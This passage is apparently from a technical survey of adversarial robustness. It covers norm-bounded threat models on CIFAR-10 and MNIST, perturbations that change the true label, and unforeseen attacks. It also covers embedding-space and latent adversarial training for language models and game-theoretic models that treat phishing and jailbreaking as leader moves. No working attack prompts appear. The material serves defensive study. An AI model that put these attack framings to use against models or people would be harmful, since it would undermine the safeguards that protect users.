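A small perturbation can still fall outside a particular norm ball. On a CIFAR-10 image, an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows perturbations with an ℓ2 norm of up to 1.74, more than three times the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5. But an attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 can change a single pixel value by 0.5, which is 16 times the ℓ∞ limit. Neither ball contains the other, so robustness in one does not guarantee robustness in much of the other.

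Protecting against both can be impossible. Tramèr and Boneh (2019) prove this in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* for a simple data set with one strong feature and many weak ones. Suppose the strong feature is 1 for positive inputs and −1 for negative ones. Each of 10,000 weak features has a mean of 0.02 for positive inputs and −0.02 for negative ones, with a standard deviation of 1. Together the weak features identify the class about 98% of the time.

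An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.04 can take a positive input and shift all its weak features to a mean of −0.02. An attacker with an ℓ1 budget of 2 can take a negative input and raise its strong feature from −1 to 1. Both attacks produce inputs with a strong feature of 1 and weak features that average −0.02. No classifier can tell which class such an input came from, so every classifier's average error over the two attacks is at least ½.

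Results on real images are less extreme. Tramèr and Boneh trained networks on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 and tested them on 1,000 images. A network trained on ℓ∞ attacks alone kept 71.0% accuracy under those attacks. The table shows accuracy when the attacker could also use ℓ1 perturbations of up to 2000/255 (about 7.8), or rotate the image by up to 30° and shift it by up to three pixels. In the last column, the attacker could also blend two attacks, for example by using half of each budget.

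| Attacker's options | Trained on ℓ∞ only | Trained on the worse attack for each image | The same network, blended attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ or ℓ1 | 16.4% | 61.1% | 58.0% |
| ℓ∞ or rotation and shift | 8.7% | 65.7% | 56.0% |

Training on both attacks recovers most of the loss. The resulting network keeps 61.1% accuracy against either attack. The best one could hope for is 66.2%, the accuracy under ℓ1 attacks of the best network trained only on them. For a linear classifier, a blend of two norm-bounded perturbations changes the score by a weighted average of their separate effects, so it can never do more damage than the stronger of the two. Rotations do not add up in this way, so blending matters more for them than for the two norms.

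On MNIST, training against ℓ∞, ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks together gave a network with only about 50% accuracy, partly because adversarial training had hidden the gradients. The network learned to ignore pixel values below the ℓ∞ budget of 0.3. An ℓ1 or ℓ2 attacker can raise a few dark pixels above that level, but the gradient is zero while the pixels are dark, so PGD misses these changes. Gradient-free attacks found the errors.

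*Auto-ART* (2026) scored ten recent networks from RobustBench on their worst norm instead of ℓ∞ alone, and accuracy fell by 23.5 points on average. ℓ1 attacks were consistently the most damaging to networks trained under ℓ∞. The size of the drop depends on the budgets chosen for the other norms, so it is better evidence that ℓ∞ accuracy overstates robustness than of how much it does.

*Robust CurveMoE* (August 2026) uses a network with several specialised parts and sends each input to the most suitable ones. On CIFAR-100, the network classified 18.23% of images correctly under attacks in all three norms, compared with 15.86% for the better of two earlier methods. On ImageNet-100, a smaller version of ImageNet, the figures were 39.65% and 37.52%. Without attacks, the network classified 73.58% of ImageNet-100 images correctly, so the attacks caused errors on almost half of those images.

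### Perturbations that change the right answer

A norm bound can also allow too much, because some perturbations within it change the correct label. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, searched for such cases on MNIST. For each digit, their program found the most similar training image of another class, allowing for small rotations and shifts, and used it to alter the digit within the bound. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled the results. An attack counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label.

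With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, the program succeeded on 21% of digits and the researcher on 26%. Raising the budget to 0.4 increased the program's success rate to 37% and the researcher's to 88%.

One network was proven to keep its accuracy, measured only against the original labels, above 87% under any perturbation of up to 0.4. On the program's 100 altered digits, it gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with the people only 63% of the time (the paper's introduction says 60%). On the handmade digits, it agreed with them 12% of the time.

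Training for robustness made this problem worse. On digits that people had relabelled after a change of 0.3, an undefended network agreed with the new labels 33% of the time, and a PGD-trained network never did. The samples are small, and a budget of 0.4 on MNIST is very large compared with budgets for other data sets. But the invalid CIFAR-10 images found by Bartoldson and colleagues show that the problem also exists at ordinary budgets.

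A smaller budget would not fully solve the problem, because the norm can assign a larger size to a harmless change than to one that changes the correct label. Suppose that a change of size 1 in one direction turns a 3 into a 5, while a change of size 1.5 in another direction only adds a smudge. A budget below 1 excludes the 5 but gives no protection against the smudge, and any budget large enough to cover the smudge also requires the network to call the 5 a 3.

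The distance could instead depend on the image, so that changes to a digit's strokes count for more than changes to its background. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) defines threat models this way, with the norm as the special case where the distance doesn't depend on the image. But Tramèr and colleagues prove that a perfect distance would be as hard to build as a perfect classifier. If images of the same class were always closer together than images of different classes, one labelled example per class would be enough to classify every image by its nearest example.

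### Attacks nobody trained for

The min–max formula does not require a norm, so a defender can replace the norm ball with any set of changes, such as small rotations, and look for the worst one. Croce and colleagues list versions that limit spatial distortion, colour changes, or how far an attacker moves brightness around the image. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) proposes a general shift from norm-bounded to model-based robustness, in which a learned model of natural variation generates the changes. Each version still requires the defender to know in advance what the attacker will do.

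*Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019) tests networks on attacks they were not trained on. One attack adds snow to a photograph and optimises the flakes to cause an error. Light snow optimised this way caused more errors than heavy snow placed at random, and random versions of the attacks had little effect on classifiers. The paper also found that robustness from ℓ∞ training transferred poorly to the new attacks, and that ℓ2 training did better.

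*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) uses a similar design on a larger scale. It trains networks only against ℓ∞ attacks and tests them on 23 kinds of perturbation across six data sets. Twelve of the 23 come from running AutoAttack's four attacks under each of three norms, so more than half of the perturbation types are still norm-bounded.

### A ball around words

In a language model, a defender can put a norm ball around a word's embedding and search it with gradient steps, as SALT does, but most points in the ball don't correspond to any word.

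Suppose word embeddings have two coordinates, with "good" at (1.0, 0.2), "great" at (1.1, 0.3), "bad" at (0.9, −0.1) and "fine" at (0.5, 0.6). An ℓ2 ball of radius 0.2 around "good" contains "great" but not "fine". A radius of 0.65 includes "fine" but also "bad", which reverses the meaning. A model that is robust in the smaller ball is safe against an attacker who swaps "good" for "great", but it has no guarantee against one who adds a sentence, because the ball only covers changes to existing words.

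A weakness inside the ball may also be useless to a real attacker, who has to type words. If the damaging point lies between the embeddings of "good" and "great", the attacker must choose one of those words and may lose the effect. Latent adversarial training, which perturbs the activations of a network's hidden layers, has the same problem because there may be no prompt that produces the perturbed activations. Accuracy under embedding or latent attacks can therefore be higher or lower than accuracy under text attacks, and only tests with text can show how much such training helps against them.

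SALT did slightly better than ordinary training on questions that people wrote to fool language models, which is a little evidence of this kind. Those questions were fixed in advance, whereas participants in the competition run by Nasr and colleagues could adapt to the defence they faced.

### Games played in messages

Some recent models have no norm bound and let the players choose text. In *LLM-Stackelberg Games* (Zhu, 2025), the leader writes a prompt for a language model, which produces a message. The follower reads the message and writes a prompt for a second language model, which produces the reply or decision. In the paper's main example, the leader sends a phishing email tailored to one person, and the follower decides how to respond.

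The attacker leads here because the recipient sees his message before she acts. Zhu also treats a user who tries to jailbreak a language model as the leader. This order fits a recipient who decides how to read each message when it arrives. If a developer has already fixed how the model will respond, she has committed first, like a defender who publishes a rule for cleaning images, and the attacker is again the follower.

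Zhu's leader doesn't need to know how the follower thinks. He can form a conjecture, a simplified model of how she responds to each message, and choose the prompt that works best against it. In equilibrium, the conjecture must be the closest match to her actual behaviour among the models he considers. In practice he would have to learn it from her replies, and he could get stuck with a wrong one. Suppose he believes that she opens 20% of fake invoices and 10% of fake delivery notices. He sends only invoices, and she opens 20% of them, as he expected. If she would have opened 40% of the delivery notices, he never finds out.

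*Beyond Local vs. External* (Yao, Shi et al., 2026) applies a game of this kind to privacy instead of misclassification. A company wants help from an outside language model without revealing its research question. One model splits the question into vaguer ones, a second tries to reconstruct the original from them, and the two take turns training. The first model's reward is answer quality minus a penalty for leakage, so nothing bounds how far it can rewrite the question.

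On biomedical questions, the attacker's first guess succeeded 18.41% of the time, against 19.33% for the safest rival method. The answers also scored higher on word overlap, at 21.35 against at most 19.42 for the rivals. Sending the original question to the outside model scored 24.96. The privacy gain is less than one percentage point, so the improvement in answers is the stronger result.

### Budget, goals, knowledge and rounds

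The norm-bounded game also assumes that the defender knows the budget. Suppose fooling network A takes a perturbation of 9/255 on each image, while fooling network B takes 4/255 on half the images and 20/255 on the rest. A's robust accuracy is then 100% at a budget of 8/255 and 0% at 10/255, while B's is 50% at both, so the ranking reverses. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) shows that such reversals happen in practice even with slightly different budgets, and recommends plotting robust accuracy against the budget. The drop in accuracy can be steep. For example, a network trained on MNIST at a budget of 0.3 has very little robustness at 0.4.

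Some errors do not help the attacker, although a zero-sum game treats every error as a gain for him. Gilmer and colleagues give the example of a driver who alters his licence plate to avoid speeding fines. If the camera misreads the plate, a person may review the photograph, and the driver gains nothing. He would do better with a spray that makes the plate unreadable to people as well. Errors also differ in how much they harm the defender, since blocking an important email is worse than letting through an advertisement. A bound on the error rate still holds in these cases, but it does not measure the harm.

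Assuming that the attacker knows the whole model is cautious, but it protects the defender only if she is also right about which changes he can make to the input. The attacker who drew lines on MNIST digits knew nothing about the network's parameters and succeeded because he could make larger changes than the defender assumed.

Finally, the game has a single round, whereas spam filtering has many, and a defender who sees one round's attacks can train on them before the next. Gilmer and colleagues note that this gives her a large advantage against any attack that does not depend on her model, because its inputs follow a fixed pattern that she can learn to detect. An attacker who adapts to each new filter removes that advantage, as the spammer did in Dalvi and colleagues' experiments. Robust accuracy covers only the attacker's first reply to one commitment, so it does not measure how quickly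 the defender recovers.

### Several possible attackers

A defender who does not know which attacker she will face can assign a probability to each type. In a Bayesian Stackelberg game, she commits to a strategy q, and an attacker of type t, who knows his own type, answers with his best response aₜ(q). If type t has probability pₜ, she solves

$$\min_q\;\sum_t p_t\,\mathrm{loss}\big(q,\,a_t(q)\big).$$

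Suppose the defender has two networks, A and B, and can secretly pick one at random for each input. A strong attacker can fool either network but needs a different perturbation for each, so he targets the one she uses more often. A weak attacker has an old attack that fools only network A. The table shows her error rate on the inputs they attack.

| Defender's commitment | Weak attacker | Strong attacker | Average if 20% are strong | Average if 90% are strong |
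|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fair coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Always B | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

If fewer than half of the attackers are strong, the defender should always use B. If more than half are, she should toss the coin, and no other probabilities do better.

Misjudging the probabilities can raise the defender's error. If she expects 20% strong attackers and meets 90%, her error is 0.9 instead of 0.5. If she expects 90% and meets 20%, it is 0.5 instead of 0.2. The coin's error is 0.5 for any mix of attackers, so it is the safe choice for a defender who doesn't know the mix. The same reasoning leads to the ordinary worst-case game, which in effect puts all the probability on the strongest attacker.

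The simplest prior is the share of inputs that come from an attacker. A robust network is worth using if its gain on attacked inputs outweighs its loss on clean ones. If attacks reduce the best ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier to 0% accuracy, the leading robust network is 73.71 points more accurate under attack and 5.82 points less accurate on clean inputs. The break-even share is 5.82/(5.82 + 73.71), or about 7.3%. Gilmer and colleagues reprint a similar comparison, in which one robust training method beat an undefended network only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time. That comparison used a ten-step attack, and a stronger attack on the robust network would raise the threshold.

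A company could estimate these shares from past incidents, but its records mostly contain the attacks it caught. The shares also depend on the defence. In the example above, a defender who always uses B makes the old attack useless, so weak attackers will either give up or learn to attack B. If they learn, the 20% she started with is out of date, and she has to solve the game again with new probabilities.

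There is little evidence from deep networks. In *Mixed Bayesian Stackelberg Strategies for Robust Adversarial Classifiers*, Quadri let a defender choose at random between an ordinary CIFAR-10 network and a version retrained on perturbed images. One attacker type used a weaker version of PGD and the other used a stronger one. The mixture's accuracy rose noticeably only when the weak attacker was at least 60% likely. With the ResNet-56 network, the mixture's accuracy ranged from 45.84% to 48.69% for the weaker pair of attackers.

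Those figures are little evidence of what a good mixture could achieve. The retrained networks classified only about 10% to 35% of clean images correctly, whereas PGD training normally leaves accuracy above 80%. Quadri also generated the perturbations against the ordinary network alone, not the retrained one, and the text and tables are inconsistent about which attack produced some of the numbers. A fair test would start from two reasonably accurate networks and let each type of attacker respond to the actual mixture, for example with ARC.
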